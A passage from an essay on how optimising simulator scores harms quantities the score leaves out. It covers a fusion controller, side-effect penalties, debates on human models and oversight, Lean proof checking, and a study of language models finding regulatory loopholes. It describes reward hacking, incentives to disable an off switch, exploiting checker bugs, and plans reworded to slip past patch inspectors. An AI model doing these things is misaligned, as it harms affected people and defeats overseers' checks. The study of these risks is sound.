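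Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation system that has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, and total value is the sum of the four attributes. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system scored only on revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and, if attributes cannot be negative, lowers the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the score, and in each case the system eventually left people worse off than at the start.

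### When omissions are harmless

The result depends heavily on the shared constraint. If a and b each had a separate limit of 10, the optimiser could raise a without lowering b. Sometimes two qualities improve together. A smoother gait could be both faster and easier on a robot's gears, so optimising for speed alone might also make the gears last longer.

For the omission to do harm, the trade-off must also become a bad one. If the design's true value were a + b, it would stay at 10 however the optimiser divided the budget. Both theorems describe the end of optimisation, but in the first example, an optimiser that stopped anywhere between a = 3 and a = 7 would have improved the design despite the omission.

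Whether an omission is dangerous therefore depends partly on the world outside the simulator. A simulator that includes a but not b contains no trade-off between them. An optimiser inside it searches only for ways to raise a, and b falls in the real world if those ways use it up. This is probably common in machines, where speed, strength and durability depend on the same motors and materials.

An optimiser can harm a quantity the simulator leaves out even when raising the score doesn't require harming it. If two designs have equal scores, the optimiser ranks them equally, even if one does great damage to that quantity. If the damaging design scores slightly higher, the optimiser ranks it first.

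### The fusion controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Without constant control, the plasma would touch the walls, lose its energy and damage the machine. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) trained a neural network in simulation to control the plasma. The network then ran without further training on TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, where it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

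The reward measured how closely the plasma matched targets such as its position, shape and electric current. Degrave and colleagues write that a good reward is "minimally specified", to give the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible. The equations they describe for the simulator cover the currents in the coils and the vessel, the shape of the plasma and its total current, but not mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers did add some limits by hand, such as ending a training run with a large penalty if the current in a coil went too high.

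Martin Riedmiller, who leads a team at DeepMind and worked on the project, described an early experiment on the podcast TalkRL. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible. It did so partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists knew about this strain and would never have designed such a controller, but the people who wrote the reward did not know about it. The physicists asked the team not to use the controller again because they feared it would eventually break something.

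Dharna and colleagues report that after the team removed those coils from the controller's actions and retrained it, the controller held the plasma without the strain. Riedmiller describes the fix a little differently, as a constraint against using the coils "in that way".

The transfer from simulation to reality worked, and the plasma stayed stable on the real machine as it had in the simulator. Anyone comparing the simulated and real scores would have judged the experiment a success, because neither score included the strain. Experts who knew the machine were watching and recognised the problem after one experiment.

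The case fits the theorem only loosely. Riedmiller gives no measurement of the strain, so it is unclear whether more training would have increased it. The shared constraint also seems to have been weak, because a controller that avoided the strain could do the job too. The original reward did not favour that controller.

Engineers often deal with a missing quantity by writing a rule instead of extending the physics. This can work well, but only for dangers they already know about. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues marked currents near zero as undesirable during training, and the controller learned to command higher voltages when it reversed a current. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes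 a later controller for another machine, trained in a learned model. Its designers limited changes in the voltage commands to 20 volts per millisecond to protect the hardware, and they penalised any coil whose current crossed zero more than once.

### Three kinds of omission

A quantity can be missing from a score for different reasons, and the repair depends on the reason.

| Omission | Example | Repair |
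|---|---|---|
| Never modelled | Mechanical strain in the tokamak | New physics, or a rule that restricts the actions |
| Modelled but not scored | Impact forces in version 4 of Ant, by default | A new term in the reward |
| Scored but never computed | Impact forces in version 4 of Humanoid | A bug fix |

The supports missing from the first solar-panel simulator were never modelled either, and neither was the breaking point of the throwing robot's arm.

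Ant and Humanoid are walking tasks in Gymnasium, the collection that includes Half Cheetah. The robot in Ant has four legs, and the one in Humanoid has two. In the current version of each task, the robot earns points for staying healthy and moving forward, and loses points for large torques and for violent contact with its surroundings (the contact cost).

According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation, version 4 left the contact cost out of the reward unless the user switched it on. MuJoCo still calculated the contact forces to simulate the ant's movement. A more alarming example of the same kind is the simulated care robot that pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm.

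According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, a bug in version 4 made the contact cost always zero. The formula appeared to penalise hard impacts, but the optimiser received no penalty for them. Version 5 calculates the cost correctly.

A similar fault had appeared years earlier. In 2019, GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the ant's state were always zero. These were the contact forces, which should not all be zero when the ant is standing on the ground. The fault occurred with MuJoCo 2.0 and also affected Humanoid.

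Other users asked whether they could still trust published results. One replied that comparing scores across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but comparing algorithms on the same version was as valid as before. That is reasonable for research on algorithms, but it would not help someone who wanted a robot that put its feet down gently.

A missing penalty is hard to notice because it never lowers a score. A stamping policy, for example, scores higher without the contact cost. pratikac found the fault by reading the state directly. An automatic test could also find it by dropping the robot on the floor and checking that the penalty is above zero.

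Even a reward term that works may have little effect. By default, version 5 of Ant limits each of 78 force and torque readings to between −1 and 1, so a reading of 500 counts the same as a reading of 5. It then squares the limited readings, adds them up and multiplies the sum by 0.0005. The contact cost therefore never exceeds 0.039 points per step, while the ant receives 1 point per step just for staying healthy.

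### Penalising change in general

Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers have tried to penalise unnecessary change of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β × d(s_new; s_base)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s_new is the state after the action, s_base is a baseline state, d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase to avoid the penalty for breaking it, but will still break eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

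#### What to compare with

Choosing the baseline is difficult. Using the starting state gives the robot a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the robot had never acted. This causes a different problem when a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation.

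The proposed solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. Because some effects take time, such as the fall of a vase that the robot has just placed on the belt, the method also calculates what would follow from each resulting state if the robot then stayed still.

#### How to measure a change

Relative reachability measures how many possibilities an action has closed off:

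d = (1/N) × Σ max( R(s_base; x) − R(s_new; x), 0 )

The sum runs over all N states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, R is the probability that it can ever get there.

A room with 10 positions for the robot and one vase, either intact or broken, has 20 states. Once the vase breaks, the robot can never return to the 10 states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. With two vases there are 40 states, and breaking both leaves only 10 reachable, for a penalty of 0.75. With a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking them all is just under 1. The penalty grows with the damage, unlike a simpler measure that gives 1 for any irreversible action, but the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

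Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the robot could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals that the robot is not trying to reach:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the robot could still get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and "nothing" means not acting. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty counts increases in these scores as well as decreases. If only decreases counted, a robot whose operators were about to switch it off could prevent this without a penalty, since staying on would raise the score it could get on every goal.

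Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where a robot could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to reach one goal tends to go with the ability to reach others. Reaching the target ended the episode, and with it the chance to reach any auxiliary goal, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ was above 1, the robot never finished.

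### The blind spot

These penalties can measure changes only in quantities that the simulator models. Suppose the full state of the world is (m, u), where m is the part the simulator models and u is the rest. The distance d depends only on m, so two actions that lead to the same m receive the same penalty, even if one leaves u untouched and the other ruins it.

Removing the vase from the simulated 20-state room leaves 10 states, one for each robot position. The robot can reach all 10 before and after it hits the real vase, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0, whatever the value of β. Random auxiliary goals have the same limit, because each one is a function of the simulator's states and actions.

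A general penalty may still prevent some harm to unmodelled quantities, because that harm often comes with large changes in modelled ones, which the penalty discourages. In the tokamak, for example, the strain came from using certain coils, and the simulator did calculate coil currents. But Turner and colleagues found their correlation among goals defined inside the same small worlds, so it does not show that disruption inside a simulator correlates with damage outside it.

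The penalty could also make matters worse. For example, a simulated corridor might contain a vase but not the wet paint on the floor beside it. Without the penalty, the robot would walk straight through the vase, but the penalty would lead it to walk around the vase and through the paint.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists other weaknesses of attainable utility preservation. The method requires the best possible score on every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. The paper's own version accepts other ways of scoring an action's effects. It also makes progress on the last two weaknesses by adjusting λ during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Controlling that rate still requires a person or system to recognise undesirable outcomes when they happen, so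 unrecorded harm would not count towards it.

### Learning about side effects after deployment

A side effect that a simulator cannot register may still show up in the real world. Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues have the system learn about its side effects after deployment, including from human feedback. Designers then don't have to foresee every problem, but people have to notice the harm and report it.

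In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of such feedback, a person checks the world at regular intervals and can change how the robot is scored or switch it off. If nothing else limits the robot, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one. The researchers therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for a scored one.

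Under this assumption, the person should score whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of the shared resource. In the two-part example, the person scores a when a = 3, because an extra unit adds about 0.29 if it goes to a and 0.19 if it goes to b. If they check after every unit, they can stop the robot at a = 5, where the value is highest, but if they check only every five units, the robot will already have reached a = 8, where the value is 4.24, lower than at the start. Feedback therefore works only if people check often enough to keep up with the robot's changes.

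The person also has to be able to observe b. The physicists in Lausanne could, and one experiment gave them enough information. But if a rare side effect occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, observers need to watch about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Slow harm may not show for years, and sudden harm may give no warning before it breaks a machine.

People also have to turn their feedback into a score, which can easily introduce a new error. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, which earns a large reward but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. If the score gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, staying there earns more on average, so the agent never moves on. A designer who learned that a robot was ruining its batteries and added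 a small reward for time spent on the charger could run into the same problem.

### Measuring the harm

The known cases show that optimisation can harm quantities that a simulator leaves out, but they do not show how often this happens, because no one would notice an omitted quantity that stayed the same or improved.

An experiment could correct for this by choosing the omissions at random.

1. In a detailed simulator, list the quantities that users care about, such as impact force, energy use and motor torque. Record in advance which direction is worse for each.
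2. Pick some of them at random and leave them out of the score.
3. Train several policies, save copies at regular intervals, and record the omitted quantities alongside the score.
4. Train other policies with every quantity in the score, and compare the two groups at the same level of performance on the task.

If omissions are mostly harmless, some omitted quantities should improve and others worsen, with no trend as the score rises. If optimisation pushes them systematically, most should get worse, and more so in later copies of the policy. The two-part example predicts that the true value improves early in training and deteriorates later. A study that measured only the final policies would miss this reversal.

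If 20 omitted quantities were independent and equally likely to improve or worsen, 15 or more would worsen by chance only about 2% of the time. But real quantities such as torque, heat and energy use tend to rise together, so 20 of them may provide only as much evidence as five or six independent ones.

Gymnasium already allows a small version of this test. Setting the weight of the contact cost to zero in version 5 of Ant removes the penalty but leaves the contact forces in the robot's observations. Researchers could train with and without the penalty and compare the impacts at equal speeds. They would have to raise the default limit on the forces first, because it caps the penalty at 0.039 points, which might be too small to make a difference.

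If no simulator models a quantity, researchers would have to measure it on a real robot, for example with strain, temperature or vibration sensors. They could then compare policies with increasingly high simulated scores against a hand-tuned controller. Comparing them at equal performance matters here too, because a faster robot will usually heat its motors more, whatever controller it uses. If the optimised policy causes more heat or strain than another controller that does the job equally well, the excess is harm that wasn't needed to improve performance.

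## Whether simulated tasks avoid modelling people

No part of the fusion controller's simulator represented a person, and the network learned from computed plasma shapes and coil currents without anyone rating its behaviour. It therefore suits the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an audit is more independent when the system under inspection has no model of the inspectors. Other simulated tasks may suit it less well, because people can enter a task in several ways:

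- The simulator may contain people, as a traffic simulation does.
- The specification may show what people want, even if nobody appears in the simulation.
- The system that performs the task may have learned about people elsewhere.

If engineers asked a language model to write the fusion controller, for example, the simulator and the reward would contain no more information about people than before. But the model would have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

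### The costs of leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to do without human models, partly because such models help make a system useful. A system that learns from people's preferences gets direct information about what would help them. Without that information, somebody has to turn a useful goal into a precise task that does not depend on people, and even a complete solution to the task might not do much good. They give theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as examples of such tasks, and doubt that access alone to a system that had mastered them would lead to the future people want.

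Tasks also contain information about the people who set them, even when the task is an abstract puzzle. Kumar and Garrabrant call this information implicit human models. A capable system could infer from Half Cheetah's reward formula that somebody wanted a robot to run forwards and preferred it not to waste effort. That is far too little to help the system fool an inspector, but a richer task could reveal much more.

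Their remaining worries are about competition. Hand-written objectives often omit things people care about, so developers are tempted to have the system infer what they meant, and nobody knows how to automate that without modelling people. Copying parts of human thinking may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks, and those parts may encode human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should probably decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

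### What a room shows about its owner

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed how much a system can learn from its surroundings alone. In one example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never seen Alice do anything, but the vase is still intact after she has been walking around the room, which suggests that she avoids breaking vases.

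Their algorithm describes each state by a list of features, f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s). It looks for the weights that make the present state, s₀, most likely:

θ* = the θ that maximises Σ p(history | θ)

The sum runs over every history that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice chooses almost at random between options of similar value but nearly always takes an option that is much better than the others. It then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified.

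In an invented example, Alice has two equally short routes across the room, and one goes through the vase. If she did not care about the vase, it would have a 1/2 chance of surviving one trip and a 1/1,024 chance of surviving ten. If she cared a lot, it would almost certainly survive. After one trip, an intact vase is therefore weak evidence that she cares, but after ten it is very strong evidence.

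The algorithm can also find tasks that nobody specified. In one of Shah and colleagues' small grid worlds, two apples lay in a basket near some trees, and the robot began to harvest apples even though the specified reward was zero. In another, the robot inferred from a missing battery and a running toy train that Alice wanted the train to run, and gave it the next battery. Relative reachability, the penalty for closing off possibilities, failed this test because it counted using up a battery as damage.

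The method worked less well when the room contained no evidence of Alice's preferences. If the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so an algorithm that looks for the results of human choices would miss this preference. The method also needed to know exactly how actions change the world, and people had to choose the features it used.

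*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both of those requirements by using neural networks to reconstruct what probably happened earlier. In MuJoCo tasks, its algorithm reproduced a particular skill from a single state. That state came from a policy that already had the skill, so the result doesn't mean that the starting state of a simulated robot at rest reveals much. The result is more relevant to simulators built from places where people live, because a scan of somebody's home, like the laboratory scans that Kadian and colleagues loaded into Habitat, would include the results of many human choices.

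This creates a conflict between preventing side effects and avoiding human models. Information about what people avoid breaking would help a robot prevent side effects, but it is also a small human model. The conflict is milder than it looks, because the audit argument is mainly about how people judge results. A robot can learn that Alice likes intact vases without learning how to make a broken one look intact.

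### Manipulation and oversight

In 2021 Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who had led the vase study. Garrabrant's main concern was now what an overseer could detect inside a system. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But it seemed hopeless to Garrabrant to try to tell whether a system was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of people might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

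Shah agreed that manipulation would be harder to detect in a system that models people, but was much more optimistic about oversight. Shah first argued that the amount a system learns about people depends mainly on the task and much less on who supplies the feedback, but later accepted an important exception. If people judge only the results of physics research, they pass on little about themselves, and an automatic test might replace them. If they also judge how the system reached its results, they pass on a lot about how people think. Shah guessed this could increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, but said the number was made up. In sales or marketing it would make almost no difference, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people.

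Judging a system's process also helps keep that process understandable. A simulator-defined objective usually rewards only results, so a system that learns from one may reach them by any route. Sims's swimmers earned points for speed, and the score did not favour a proper stroke over a twitch that exploited the time step. Garrabrant conceded that a system that had to discover how to reason from results alone might work in an alien way that people would struggle to follow. Avoiding human models may therefore reduce the risk of manipulation but also remove some of the oversight that could catch other faults.

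They did not agree on which risk was greater. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study both approaches because their risks differ in kind and neither looked safe. Shah thought a system confined to science would be less risky if it were somewhat more capable than people, but more frightening if it were vastly more capable. Such a system might seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people, and it could do so quickly. Shah also thought developers would usually have systems learn reasoning from people, because that would be much easier than having them discover it from scratch.

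### From proofs to bus routes

Simulated tasks vary widely in how much they involve people. The table orders five of them from least to most.

| Task | People in the simulation | What the specification gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Checking proofs | None | Which statements mathematicians care about |
| Designing molecules or optical devices | None, though some molecules act on the human body | Which properties are useful |
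| Robot locomotion | None | How people would like the robot to move |
| Driving among simulated road users | How people drive, walk and react | Which risks and delays people accept |
| Planning public transport | Who travels, when and where | How people weigh time, cost and access |

Proof checking avoids modelling people most clearly, because the rules of logic do not depend on them. Optical design comes close, since the equations for light do not depend on people either. Designing a molecule is a less clear case if the molecule is meant to be a medicine, because the simulator may need to model human cells, as in the DNA example from Dalrymple and colleagues. Even so, one can learn little from cells about how a person judges a report.

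A locomotion task usually reveals more about its designers than a molecule's target properties do, because designers add many preferences about style, such as the penalty for large torques and the range of "healthy" heights. A policy that learns only from this task still does not model the person who chose the numbers.

Driving requires much more modelling of people, because a policy has to respond to simulated people to do well. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, the policy could learn to pull out in front of them, which would be a crude form of manipulation. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) presents evidence that an agent acting among people learns their preferences without being trained to, while an agent in an environment with no people, real or simulated, does not. However, a model of when drivers brake is still quite different from a model of what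 convinces a safety engineer.

Public transport comes last because its planners must both predict what people will do and judge which outcomes are better for them. A driving simulator can use a fairly simple standard, such as avoiding collisions, but there is no comparable standard for deciding whether to delay 2,000 people to provide a bus for 20.

The table has no column for what the system already knows about people, because that depends on the system rather than the task. For example, a small network trained from scratch and a large language model can both search for the same lens, but only the language model starts with knowledge of people.

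### Mathematics as the cleanest test

Of all tasks, proving theorems should be the most likely to avoid human judgement. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

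Software checked the proof, so nobody had to read those lines and find them convincing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by that evening Lean's kernel had checked all 175,187 modules and two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof, one of them in about 28 minutes. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct.

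#### What people still had to judge

People did have to check that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. Statements from elsewhere can be harder to trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a blog for mathematicians who are learning the language, shows how easily one can go wrong. It gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

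aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement in the code is false. A Lean expert would notice this at once. For a recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, however, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the writer of the post had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones carefully.

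A valid proof can also prove something other than what a reader expects. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who heard only that a paper came with checked code could easily have been misled.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's kernel and a separate checker accepted it. The computer-security site Openwall (2026) reports that a researcher traced the cause to a bug within three days, and Lean's release notes (2026) record a fix that same day. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expected such cases to continue because AI systems are very good at exploiting these bugs. The checks on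 the Riemann proof had stronger defences. They used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, and ran them on a copy of the proof that could not execute any code hidden in the original.

#### A correct proof that nobody understands

Proof checking therefore comes about as close as any task to judging success without a human. But proving theorems may not be what mathematicians ultimately want. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people needed those ideas to find it. They then spent years explaining and simplifying the argument until students could learn it. An AI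 system can produce the solution without that work, so a solved problem is now weaker evidence of understanding.

The Riemann proof shows the gap. After the certification, Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that there was still no conventional explanation people could read. Alpöge called the code "full of garbage obviously" and suggested that the argument might become much simpler. The kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not it is tidy.

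Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of understanding have changed before, for example when computers began to assist with proofs. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with very long human proofs.

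That may well happen, and a correct proof gives them something reliable to interpret. But the goal would still involve people. To reward an AI for explanations that mathematicians understand, developers would need either mathematicians to judge the explanations or a model of what mathematicians find clear. This is the usefulness problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described, in a field where the automatic score is almost perfect.

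### What is left of the audit argument

When Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019, systems for tasks that didn't involve people, such as AlphaZero, often had no information about people. Since then, systems trained on human text have taken over many such tasks. Claude, for example, was trained on a huge amount of human writing before it worked on prime numbers. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate about 7,654 pages of mathematics into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that one of the company's experts first taught the agents "a human sense of taste".

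The audit argument still applies to many systems that learn from scratch in a physics engine. Half Cheetah's policy receives only 17 numbers about a robot's body, so it cannot infer what would impress an engineer.

The argument is much weaker for a language model that designs a lens or a bracket. The model has learned what a convincing technical report looks like, and it could use that knowledge even if the simulator contains only light and glass.

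However, a model that can write a persuasive report does not necessarily gain anything by doing so. Unlike training on human approval, training only on a simulator's score does not directly favour persuasion, so part of the case for simulator-defined objectives still holds. How much of it holds is uncertain, because most language models have also been trained on human ratings and may apply habits from that training to a technical task.

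Developers can recover more independence by auditing with an automatic or physical check, which can remain fairly independent even when the system has an excellent model of people. Knowledge of human psychology does not help a system get a false proof past Lean's kernel or make a weak bracket survive a load test. The check must differ from the one the system trained on, because the system may have learned that one's faults. The danger can also come from the system's knowledge of software instead of its knowledge of people, as the Lean bug showed.

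People still have to check the specification, as Ammann pointed out. If the same AI writes both a proof and the formal statement, a mathematician who trusts the checker could miss a misleading statement. The statement should come from somebody else, or from a library that experts have already examined, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Loopholes in a simulated society

An objective can need no human judges and still depend on models of people at every point. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated sets of rules from areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They made up another 20 and planted loopholes in them, then rewrote those 20 as rules for fictional worlds.

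Gemini-3-flash acted as the simulator, and a smaller language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores. Each round had four steps.

1. The learner received the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches made so far, and wrote several plans.
2. The simulator matched each plan to actions from a hidden list and worked out their consequences from fixed instructions.
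3. A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. Any other valid plan earned 0.5 points, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans.
4. The program turned successful exploits into new patches and added them to the next round's instructions.

Nobody told the learner to look for loopholes. In one case, the score rewarded a traveller for arriving cheaply. The learner's plan used tricks such as buying a ticket to a more distant city and leaving the journey early. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in that set.

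Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with methods that had the same number of attempts but did not change the model.

| Method | Known loopholes found, 32 real sets | 20 made-up sets | 20 fictional sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompts with new patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
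| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, but asking the model for many plans found more than half of the loopholes in those rules and did better than reinforcement learning on the fictional ones. Much of the result therefore probably came from what the model had already learned from human writing. It may have encountered some of the real loopholes, which had appeared in news reports, forums and policy documents. The fictional results suggest that it also had general knowledge of how rules fail. Training still helped, since a model trained on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted sets.

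The simulator was also a language model, so the learner could have exploited its quirks instead of the rules. Liu and colleagues had people check a sample of how it turned plans into actions, and the reviewers accepted 89.8%. The learner also could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. These checks make it unlikely that simulator errors explain most of the discoveries. However, nobody tried the plans in real institutions, and Liu and colleagues do not treat the results as a measure of real damage.

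Asking the learner to inspect its own work was a poor safeguard, because it recognised only 37% of its loopholes as exploitative. Direct requests for loopholes often led to refusals, but requests for a high score almost never did. In longer runs on the rules for drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the same exploit but changed to fit the wording of the patches, so an inspector who checked them only against that wording would have approved them.
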